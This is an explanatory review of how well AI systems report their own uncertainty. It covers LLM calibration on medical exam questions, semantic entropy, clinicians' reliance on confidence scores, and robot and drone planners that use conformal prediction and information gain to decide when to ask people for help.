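Newer models are better calibrated, at least on exam questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 questions from each of 20 medical specialties. The expected calibration error was about 0.06 for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, compared with 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy (90.4%) but was overconfident, with an error of 0.094. The average error across models ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a low overall error can hide poor calibration in a particular specialty.

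These figures don't show whether wrong answers get lower scores than right ones, because good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. Contrary to what Boie and colleagues suggest, a calibration error of 0.10 doesn't mean that at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong. A model that is always right but always states 90% confidence has the same error.

Two other studies found that stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (2026) reports slightly negative correlations between confidence and accuracy for ChatGPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, none of them statistically significant. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) tested somewhat older models on explanations for patients. The models presented 88% of their most serious errors with high confidence overall,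 from 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues made the task harder by replacing the right answer in 500 medical questions with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time and GPT-4o 38%.

GPT-5's average stated confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69%, but its accuracy fell much further, from 83% to 19%. The share of questions answered wrongly with high confidence rose from 3% to 19% for GPT-5 and from 18% to 43% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's token probability still averaged 88%, so it wouldn't have helped much.

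The test was slightly unfair because the questions contained as much information as before and lacked only the right option. The models might have chosen "none of these" more often. But clinicians can easily create the same situation by asking which of three drugs to give when the patient needs a fourth.

### How semantic entropy works

Semantic entropy solves the problem of different wordings by comparing meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, established the method, building on a 2023 paper by three of the four authors. It has four steps:

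1. The software asks the model the same question several times, with settings that allow the answers to vary. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. A language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The software calculates p for each group, which is the group's share of all the answers.
4. It computes the entropy H = −Σ p ln p over the groups.

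This is the simpler, "discrete" version. The full version also weights the answers by their token probabilities, but it performed about equally well.

Suppose a physician asks for the starting dose of a drug. Six of ten answers recommend 5 mg, three recommend 10 mg and one recommends 50 mg:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

If the ten answers all give different doses, the entropy is at its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If they are identical, the entropy is 0, since the only group has p = 1 and ln 1 = 0. So if the right dose is 5 mg and all ten answers recommend 50 mg, the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten were right.

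The method misses consistent errors because it only detects disagreement between a model's own answers. A model that learned the wrong dose from its training data, or makes the same reasoning mistake every time, will repeat the error in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and they say it doesn't address consistent errors.

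The grouping step can also cause false alarms. A strict comparison would separate "5 mg with food" from "5 mg", even though the dose is the same, because the first implies the second but not vice versa. In one of the paper's examples, the software separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" and wrongly flagged the answer.

Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, including a question set on life sciences. Entropy calculated from the exact wording averaged 0.691. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are far behind current models and probably gave arbitrary answers more often.

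### A test on radiology images

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times, and the software rejected questions with an entropy above 0.3. The study used base-10 logarithms, so this threshold equals about 0.69 nats, and the software would reject the example with three doses.

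GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained. For GPT-4.1, the paper reports a rise from 54.8% to 63.8% on 499 questions, but its separate results for the two datasets imply that the second figure should be 68.3%.

Much of the improvement came from a change in the mix of questions. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the larger dataset, which had 125 questions of each type.

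| Question about | Accuracy, all questions | Questions kept | Accuracy, kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 81.6% | 114 | 84.2% |
| Imaging plane | 71.2% | 105 | 79.0% |
| Organ | 69.6% | 75 | 77.3% |
| Abnormality | 13.6% | 11 | 36.4% |
| All | 59.0% | 305 | 79.0% |

The filter removed nearly all the questions about abnormalities, where radiologists most need help, and kept most of the questions about the type of scan, which a radiologist can answer at a glance. If the four question types had kept equal weight, accuracy would have risen to about 69% instead of 79%.

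GPT-4.1 shows the problem of consistent errors even more clearly. The filter kept 31 of its answers about abnormalities, and only three were right. The other 28 would have misled a radiologist who took low entropy as a sign of reliability.

The method is affordable for occasional questions. Generating fifteen answers and making 210 comparisons between them cost about $0.72 per question with GPT-4o and took about six seconds when run in parallel.

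### Errors that repeated questions can't reveal

*Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, August 2026) helps explain when semantic entropy is useful. In the study, a controller agent gave questions to worker agents and sampled each answer several times. It measured semantic entropy and semantic density, which is high when the answers' embeddings are close together. If either measure was poor, the controller could ask again or try another worker.

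| Accuracy | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 19% | 41% |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 70% | 78% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 96% | 93% |
| MuSiQue (combining several facts) | 55% | 45% |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 68% | 54% |

The measures helped when workers gave vague or unstable answers. They didn't reliably help with missing facts or faulty logic, and on the last two tests the extra attempts turned many right answers into wrong ones. In one example, a worker consistently named the wrong founder of the University of Pittsburgh, and the controller never flagged the answer when it used entropy alone.

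None of these tests was medical, but the same distinction probably applies to clinical questions. The answers may vary, raising the entropy, if a question is ambiguous because the physician left out the patient's age, but they probably won't if the model has learned an outdated guideline.

Stronger models could make the problem worse. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 as the worker on StrategyQA, average entropy fell from 0.95 to 0.06, and for most answers it was practically zero. The system still got more than a fifth of the questions wrong, so most of its wrong answers must have had very low entropy.

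*Semantic Energy* (2025) tries to close this gap by replacing semantic entropy with a measure based on the Boltzmann distribution from physics. In cases where semantic entropy indicated confidence, the new measure improved the AUC by more than 13% on average. A hospital could also check answers against a drug database, a method that doesn't depend on the model's consistency.

### What clinicians do with advice and confidence scores

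Clinicians can follow wrong advice even when they would have been right on their own. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82% to 46%.

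Advice can still be useful overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with help from a language model. They adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, but they also gave up their own correct answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong.

Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) kept their own correct answer in 86% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but adopted the AI's correct advice in only 10% of the cases where they had been wrong themselves. A confidence score that only made them more cautious about the AI's advice would hardly help, but a high score on correct answers might lead them to accept more of it.

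*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested how confidence scores affected 28 healthcare professionals making decisions about breast cancer. High scores substantially increased trust but led to overreliance and reduced diagnostic accuracy. When scores were low, participants trusted the AI less, agreed with it less often and took longer to make a diagnosis.

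The extra time could be worthwhile if low scores mark the answers that are wrong. If they don't, clinicians spend longer on correct answers and approve wrong ones more readily. The study followed the same people as the interface changed, so practice or fatigue may also have affected the results.

Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which expressing uncertainty reduced users' overreliance on a language model's answers. This is compatible with the breast cancer results, since a warning can make people more careful even if a high score makes them less careful. Developers therefore need to test how users respond to both low and high scores.

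### Uncertainty bands for nurse scheduling

Clinicians also have to understand the format of the score. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 12 ward managers and four nurses at a German hospital used forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences. One version had a shaded band around the forecast line, which was wider when the forecast was less certain. The band showed the 95% prediction interval, the range meant to contain the real value 95% of the time.

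Most participants misread the band. When asked which days had the most or least uncertainty, they often picked the days where the band was highest or lowest instead of where it was widest or narrowest. The table gives average F1 scores for the version with bands, where 1 means a participant named exactly the right days.

| Question | F1 |
|---|---|
| Days that need a change in staffing | 0.94 |
| Days with the lowest care demand | 0.70 |
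| Days with the least uncertainty about care demand | 0.38 |
| Days with the most staff absences | 0.72 |
| Days with the most uncertainty about absences | 0.31 |

An information button explained how to read the band, but the errors persisted. When the band was present, participants' confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, although they were almost as good at finding the days that needed action. Lower confidence isn't necessarily harmful when a forecast is uncertain, but these participants had mostly misunderstood the band, so their doubts can't have reliably reflected the forecast's uncertainty.

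Some also didn't see how to use the information. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another suggested planning a staffing buffer on days when absences were hard to predict.

Rollwagen and colleagues recommend colour-coded risk categories, written warnings above a set threshold, details on request and a suggested action. These recommendations are sensible but untested, because the study used only bands. Rollwagen and colleagues also cite a 2024 skin cancer screening experiment in which a frequency format helped people adjust their reliance. For a drug dose, a frequency format might read "about 3 in 10 answers like this are wrong".

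The same participants also judged suggested changes to a shift plan, with and without a short explanation. They accepted about 4.5 of 6 suggestions either way. But they spent a smaller share of their viewing time on the plan when explanations were shown (a median of 64% instead of 71%), so reading the explanations may have partly replaced checking the plan.

### A trial that followed patients

Unlike these experiments, which measured decisions on test cases, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening measured what happened to patients. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.

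*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the trial's full results. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and had no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced reading workload by 44%.

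This is strong evidence because the follow-up between screenings can reveal cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed at the screening.

A risk score estimates how likely a woman is to have cancer, while a confidence score estimates how likely the AI's output is to be correct. If the software estimates a 2% risk, the radiologist sees the same 2% whether the software learned from thousands of similar mammograms or from none, in which case the true risk could be 20%.

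Clinicians could mistake the probability a language model assigns to a word for pre-test probability, the chance that a patient has a disease as estimated before a test. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". If a model writes "pneumonia" with a token probability of 0.9, the patient doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of pneumonia.

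The Swedish trial therefore supports using risk scores to allocate radiologists' time, but it didn't test whether clinicians benefit from seeing how uncertain an AI is. A trial of that question would have to give two groups of clinicians the same AI, show its confidence scores to only one group, and follow the patients long enough to find errors that nobody caught at the time.

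## Robot and drone planners that ask before acting

A clinician who sees a low confidence score has to decide how to respond. In a robot, software can make that decision and ask the user a question when the score is low. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If the robot picks the metal one, it may damage the microwave or start a fire. But people will soon do the job themselves if the robot asks about every command.

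*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this command to introduce KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. Several later planners build on KnowNo.

### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

1. A language model receives the command, a text description of the scene and a few worked examples. It writes four possible next steps, A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
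2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software reads the probability of each letter. Comparing whole sentences would be less reliable, because longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities.
3. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose one or stop the task.

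The threshold comes from a calibration set of N earlier cases in which people have marked the right option. For each case, the software computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. If the user allows an error rate of ε, the software sorts the scores and takes

q = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new command, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

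With 19 calibration cases and a 20% error allowance, q is the 16th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.8 = 16. If that score is 0.7, the software keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. The probabilities below are invented.

| Option | Probability | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.45 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.35 | Yes |
| Put both bowls in the microwave | 0.15 | No |
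| An option not listed here | 0.05 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means.

The rule works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. So it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest 16, in which case the right option passes the threshold.

### What the guarantee covers

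KnowNo guarantees that the kept options include the right one in at least 80% of cases, on average. The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Commands drawn at random from the same users in the same kitchen meet this condition. If the robot moves to another home, or its users start giving vaguer commands, the guarantee may no longer hold.

The average also covers all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, so the threshold from a particular set can do worse than the average. About 13% of 19-case calibration sets would give a threshold that keeps the right option less than 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a slightly more cautious threshold so that the target holds for 99% of calibration sets. Labelling 400 single-step cases took about an hour and a half.

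Good results on clear commands can hide poor results on ambiguous ones. If two thirds of commands are clear and the robot keeps the right option for 95% of those, it can meet the 80% target while keeping the right option for only half of the ambiguous ones.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, though the threshold then drops and the robot asks more often. But it depends on Ren and colleagues' assumption that people always choose the right option if it is on the list and stop the robot if it isn't. The wrong answer in Austin would have violated that assumption. If people chose wrongly one time in ten, the success rate of a robot that asked for help with 67% of commands could fall by up to seven percentage points, and a guarantee of 85% would become 78%.

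### How often the robots succeeded and asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with PaLM 2, a Google language model, on two real robots. One was an arm that sorted toy food over several steps according to a person's tastes. The other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen, received commands like the one about the bowl.

| | Toy food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target for right plans | 75% | 85% |
| Right plans | 76% | 87% |
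| Completed tasks | 74% | 76% |
| Requests for help | 58% of steps | 67% of commands |
| Completed tasks if the robot never asked | 38% | 51% |

The plans met both targets. The kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly, because the guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out its plan and the scene description is right.

The arm asked at least one question in 92% of its trials. These high rates partly reflect the test commands, many of which were deliberately ambiguous. With a simpler rule, which added options until their probabilities reached a fixed total, the robot asked for help on 81% of kitchen commands to get the same share of plans right. When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E, the plans were still right 87% of the time, but the help rate rose to 86%. In the toy food experiment, the researchers simulated a person who strongly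 preferred healthy food, so the results couldn't show how often real people answer wrongly.

### Fewer needless questions

A help rate of 67% could be good or bad, depending on how many commands needed a question. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) therefore separately count over-asking, which is asking about an unambiguous command, and over-stepping, which is acting with certainty on a wrong option.

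In their method, the software retrieves three similar earlier tasks, with explanations of why certain options were valid. The model reasons about the new task in the same way before it chooses options. They tested the method on 200 tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, with and without conformal prediction, and counted a task as a success if the chosen options included the right one.

| | KnowNo | Introspective, with conformal prediction | Introspective, without it |
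|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Requests for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Over-asking (share of unambiguous tasks) | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Over-stepping (share of cases where the robot was certain) | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

KnowNo asked for clarification on about half of the commands that needed none. The explanations almost eliminated these questions and kept the statistical guarantee. They probably didn't reduce the number of confident mistakes, because the robot was also certain more often. The help rates imply roughly 16 confident mistakes in 200 tasks for both versions with conformal prediction.

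The version without conformal prediction did best but has no guarantee. The guarantee from conformal prediction is somewhat useful for a robot whose users give the same sort of commands every day, but it no longer holds if the commands change.

Robot planners have more trouble with harder commands. For *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen commands, with one ambiguous and one clear command in each pair. A good robot should ask which mug the user wants for coffee, but not whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. All the methods they tested struggled, including KnowNo, and they conclude that a model's probabilities are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. They tested only GPT-4 and older or smaller models.

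*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found a related weakness in agents that answer questions about their surroundings. Larger models, more reasoning and fine-tuning brought only superficial gains, because the models relied on the question's wording rather than on visual input. GPT-4.1 had much the same weakness in the puzzle experiment, where look-alike pieces hardly raised its uncertainty.

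### Questions from a team of robots

The number of options a central planner must compare grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot has 28 possible actions, there are 784 combinations for two robots and about 5 × 10²¹ for 15. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) instead has the robots choose in turn, each taking account of the earlier choices. Every robot has its own list of kept options, so a supervisor can see which one needs help. Before asking a person, the robots can try choosing in a different order, which resolved two of five uncertain cases.

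In simulated household missions with two robots and a 90% target, this method had a help rate of 8% with the small model Llama 3 8B, compared with 30% for a central version of KnowNo. With GPT-3.5 and teams of up to 15 robots, it planned 94.6% of missions correctly and needed help with 4.4% of decisions.

Requests add up across a team because every robot makes a decision at every step. If the requests were independent, a team of 15 would send at least one question in about half of all steps. As with KnowNo, the guarantee assumes that whoever receives these questions answers them correctly.

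### Asking people to confirm a paraphrase

A system can also state what it has understood and ask for confirmation, like a readback. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023), in *Did You Mean...?*, built such a check for a digital assistant that turns requests into short programs. When confidence is low, a second model translates the program back into an English sentence, which the user accepts or rejects before the assistant runs anything.

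In the user study, three crowdworkers judged each of 100 requests with confidence below 0.6, and the majority decided. The researchers compared this with running every program and with running only those with confidence above 0.40.

| Per 100 low-confidence requests | Correct programs run | Wrong programs run |
|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 33 | 67 |
| Run programs above the threshold | 16 | 16 |
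| Run programs that people confirm | 31 | 37 |
| Build a new program from the confirmed sentence | 40 | 28 |

The threshold is the safest choice, but it blocks about half of the correct programs. Confirmation lets nearly all of them through, but people also approved 37 of the 67 wrong ones. Building a new program from the confirmed sentence improves both figures, probably because the sentence has fewer typos and oddities than the original request.

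The best row depends on how much harm a mistake can do. A user can delete a wrong calendar entry, so a row with 40 correct programs and 28 wrong ones may be acceptable. For a robot arm near someone's hands, even 16 wrong programs may be too many.

Some of the wrong approvals were due to the paraphrases. Two different programs can produce paraphrases that mean the same to a reader, so a paraphrase may not show the error, as happened with "once" in back-translation. The crowdworkers also hadn't written the requests. The original users would know better what they wanted, but might read the paraphrase less carefully.

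In a second test, closer to KnowNo's list of options, people chose the best of up to ten paraphrases for each of 100 requests, or rewrote the request if none fitted. In the 93 cases where they chose from the list, they corrected five of 39 wrong interpretations and replaced four of 54 correct ones with wrong ones. They had most trouble at medium confidence, where they often couldn't tell similar paraphrases apart. These results do little to support the assumption that people will always choose the right option.

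### Questions that people can answer

Some wrong answers result from ambiguous questions. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) use information gain, the average drop in uncertainty about which object the person wants, to choose which feature of an object to ask about. Information gain is the same measure as the mutual information in the semantic radio link.

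If the requested cup is equally likely to be any of four (two red, one blue and one white), the initial uncertainty is 2 bits. A question about colour gets the answer "red" half the time, which leaves 1 bit, and any other answer leaves none. The question therefore gains 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits on average. If all four cups are the same size, a question about size gains nothing.

When two features are equally informative, the robot asks about the one people remember more easily. The memorability ranking comes from a survey of 1,200 people, in which printed text and colour generally came near the top and material and size near the bottom.

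Crowdworkers then answered three versions of a question about the same pictures and ranked the versions by ease. A vision-language model used each answer to pick the object.

| Question | Right object found | Average ease rank (1 = easiest of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes any question | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model chooses one feature | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Feature chosen by information gain | 88.5% | 1.36 |

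People found the second version easier than the first, but it led to more mistakes. The researchers had selected scenes that a single good question could settle, yet even the best question failed about one time in nine. Some of these failures may have occurred because the model misread correct answers.

*ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) limits the answers to "yes" or "no". The robot first finds several candidate objects, then asks questions that each split the group, such as whether the cabinet is made of metal. On one part of a simulated benchmark, success rose from 10.5% to 23.7%, and the answers shrank from an average of 110 tokens per search to four. The robot asked more questions, 2.2 instead of 1.2.

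A model with a picture of the target gave all the benchmark's answers, so the benchmark didn't test how people answer when they are tired or forget what the cabinet looked like. In two separate studies, people preferred yes-or-no questions to open ones, and preferred to answer them all together. Short answers carry a risk, however, because one mistaken "no" removes the right cabinet from the list.

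### Drones that ask only when the answer matters

A drone can often save a question by checking whether the answer would change its route. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation*, simulated a drone that searches a burning warehouse for an injured person. It can't tell whether a patch of smoke is safe to fly through. The planner works out the best route for each possibility:

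- **Similar routes:** if the two routes have nearly the same cost and shape, the smoke doesn't matter and the drone flies on.
- **Different routes:** if one route requires a long detour, a language model writes the yes-or-no question that should reduce the uncertainty most, such as "Is the smoke ahead safe to fly through?"

After the answer, the planner discards every possibility that conflicts with it and updates the map.

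| Simulated missions | Success | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 77% | 0 |
| Ask about every uncertainty | 100% | 2.0 |
| Ask only if the answer matters | 100% | 1.4 |

The researchers also ran 20 trials with a real drone, which had to pick up medicine from one of several boxes and take it to an injured person. When the drone didn't ask questions, it succeeded 35% of the time, mostly because it chose the wrong box. When it asked questions such as "Should I take the red box?", it succeeded every time. Twenty successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

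A "human operator" answered by voice, but the study doesn't describe this person. It reports that the interaction felt natural, but it included no participant study and didn't measure workload. The operator presumably knew which box held the medicine, so the trials show that the drone can use a correct answer, but not whether a rescuer could give one.

The question about smoke would be much harder to answer in a real fire. An operator who sees the same grey cloud on a screen may not know whether it is toxic, but can only answer "yes" or "no". The planner treats the answer as expert knowledge, so a guess would remove the safe route from consideration. A better prompt would accept "unknown", and the planner would then take the detour. Someone must also be free to answer questions during the flight, whereas a supervisor can receive a report of the drone's competence before take-off.

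Planners for several drones are at an earlier stage. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), which turns one instruction into a reconnaissance mission for a group of drones, lists a user study of planning time, workload and error detection as future work.

### How questions affect the people who answer

Even a correct answer can influence what the person does next in an unwelcome way. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use a chat assistant to plan everyday purchases and trips. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement. One requirement was to install a smart lock within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it personally, respect that choice, and then propose a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

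| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a plan | 81 s | 55 s |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Acceptance of correct minus acceptance of wrong | 22 points | 24 points |

People who had answered questions accepted more plans, both good and bad, and were hardly better at telling them apart. It was reasonable for them to accept somewhat more, because their plans matched their preferences, while the other group's matched only by chance. But they also accepted 60% of wrong plans when the error was in a part a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They may have assumed the assistant had already dealt with that part.

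These were shopping and travel decisions, and the effect may be weaker for trained operators. It could still matter for mission planning. A supervisor who has just told a drone which landing site to use might check the rest of the landing plan, including the altitude limit, less carefully.

The timing of an interruption also affects the person interrupted. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) cites a controlled experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which interrupting people in the middle of a computer task caused more errors, longer completion times, and more discomfort and anxiety than interrupting them at natural breaks. A robot can delay a question about the next room until its user has finished with the current one, unless it is already heading towards the smoke.

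People with less experience may find requests for help more demanding. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people followed instructions to help a robot recover from a failure, and novices reported higher average workload on all four NASA-TLX scales shown.

Researchers sometimes combine accuracy and the number of questions into one score. *PACT* (2026) divides accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks at every second step gets 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.60. One that is right 70% of the time and never asks scores higher, at 0.70, despite making three times as many mistakes. In safety-critical work, the penalty for a question should depend on the harm the question could prevent, though PACT's formula may suit a robot that tidies toys.

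Participants in *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of household robots that learn where things belong, disagreed about interruptions. One enjoyed "chatting while working", but another had already moved on to other objects when the system was still asking about the first. A third wanted a way to pause the questions when busy. Another complained that the robot responded to an answer only with "Okay, I've remembered it," which left the participant asking, "What did you remember?" A reply that repeated the content, such as "The blue mug goes on the top shelf", would have let that person correct any mistake.

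## Self-confidence reports for mission supervisors

A self-confidence report gives the likelihood, before or during a mission, that the plan will meet the supervisor's goal. It is meant to help the supervisor decide whether to start the mission and whether to leave the robot in control once it is under way, whereas a drone's question about one cloud of smoke concerns a single decision.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains one method, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, using the example of a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts. A motorcycle gang tries to intercept the truck, and roadside sensors help estimate the gang's location. A human dispatcher can approve or cancel each run but doesn't control the truck.

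The method is "factorized" because it assesses five things separately: how well the system has understood the user's intentions, how accurate its model of the world is, how good its planner is (solver quality), how acceptable the likely results are (outcome assessment), and how well it has performed in the past. Israelsen and colleagues give full calculations for solver quality and outcome assessment.

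### How outcome assessment works

1. The supervisor sets a minimum acceptable result, such as a deadline.
2. The software simulates the plan many times and records the result of each run.
3. It calculates how far the runs exceed the minimum on average, counting those that fall short as zero. This is the upper partial moment, or UPM.
4. It calculates the average shortfall in the same way, counting runs that meet the minimum as zero. This is the lower partial moment, or LPM.
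5. It combines the two into a score. In its simplest form, this is

score = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

The score is 1 if every run exceeds the minimum, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if the gains and shortfalls balance.

Suppose a drone has to deliver medicine, and seven of ten simulated flights take 50 minutes while the other three take 80 because of strong wind.

| Deadline | Flights on time | UPM | LPM | Score |
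|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 0% | 0 | 14 | −1 |
| 60 minutes | 70% | 7 | 6 | 0.08 |
| 75 minutes | 70% | 17.5 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

With the 60-minute deadline, seven flights are 10 minutes early and three are 20 minutes late. The UPM is 0.7 × 10 = 7, the LPM is 0.3 × 20 = 6, and the score is 1/13, or about 0.08.

The plan is identical in all three rows. Even if the planner were certain that no faster route exists, the score for a 45-minute deadline would still be −1. The doughnut truck followed the best possible plan for its model of the world, but it also scored below zero because the gang caught it slightly more often than it reached its destination in 10,000 simulations. A better planner wouldn't have helped, because the mission was too hard.

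The score also depends on how late flights are, so it is not a probability of success. Three flights in ten are late with either of the longer deadlines, but the score rises from 0.08 to 0.84 because the delays are shorter. That makes sense if a 20-minute delay is much worse than a five-minute one, but it is misleading if the medicine is useless after the deadline. Israelsen and colleagues describe a variant for such cases that counts only how often runs meet the minimum, which would give 0.4 for both deadlines.

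Converting the score into words can hide this problem. In a navigation study described below, participants were shown the words "very good" for any confidence score of 0.75 or more. A supervisor who reads "very good" probably doesn't expect 30% of flights to be late.

### Checking whether the planner is good enough

Computing the best plan can take too long on a large road network, so robots often use approximate planners. These can produce a bad plan that makes an easy mission look impossible. In one example, a planner stopped before its calculations settled on a good plan, and every simulated run fell below the minimum. The outcome score was −1, although the road network had several escape routes and a properly computed plan did much better. A dispatcher who saw only that score would have cancelled a feasible delivery.

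Solver quality is meant to reveal this by comparing the robot's planner with a trusted planner that has more time and computing power. Running the trusted planner before every mission would be impractical, so the researchers ran it in advance on 341 random road networks and trained neural networks to predict its results on new ones. The software compares the average and spread of these predicted results with those of simulated results from the robot's own planner. A score of 1 means the two planners are about equally good, 0 means the robot's planner is much worse, and 2 means it is much better.

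A planner that is good enough for one mission can do poorly on another. On a network with 13 intersections, planners that looked at least six steps ahead did about as well as the trusted planner, which looked nine steps ahead. On a network with 45 intersections, planners that looked seven or ten steps ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 steps ahead. However, a planner that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83 on the larger network. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the seven- and ten-step planners detected enough danger to hold back, and lost points for loitering.

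Both scores depend on the accuracy of the simulation. If the gang starts to ambush trucks at a bridge and the simulation doesn't include this, the report can show high confidence in a run that will probably fail. Semantic entropy has a similar weakness, because it is low when a language model gives the same wrong answer every time.

### The delivery experiment

*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises the results of a 2019 experiment in which 255 people recruited online supervised the doughnut truck in a simulation. Each participant decided whether to dispatch the truck on each of 40 missions. All of them saw a map, and different groups also saw an outcome report, a solver-quality report, both or neither. Participants earned more for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught a truck they had dispatched, and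 lost a little if they cancelled.

The reports had a strong positive effect on participants' total scores, a weaker one on their trust ratings and almost none on how long they took to decide. People who received both reports did best. This is good evidence that the reports helped, because the control group supervised the same truck without them. But the truck's model probably matched the simulated world closely, and real missions would be less predictable.

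Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a sign that people's expectations were reasonably well calibrated. But an average can't show this, and the same problem applied to the uncertainty bars for drivers in snow. The dispatch decisions are more informative because they can be checked against whether the gang caught the truck.

### When people could take the controls

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 online participants share control with a robot. They had to get it across a grid that was mostly dark until the robot explored it. Driving into a crater ended the mission, and debris could throw the robot off course while it drove itself. Unlike the dispatchers, who could only approve or cancel, participants could switch between automatic and manual control at any time, or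 abort.

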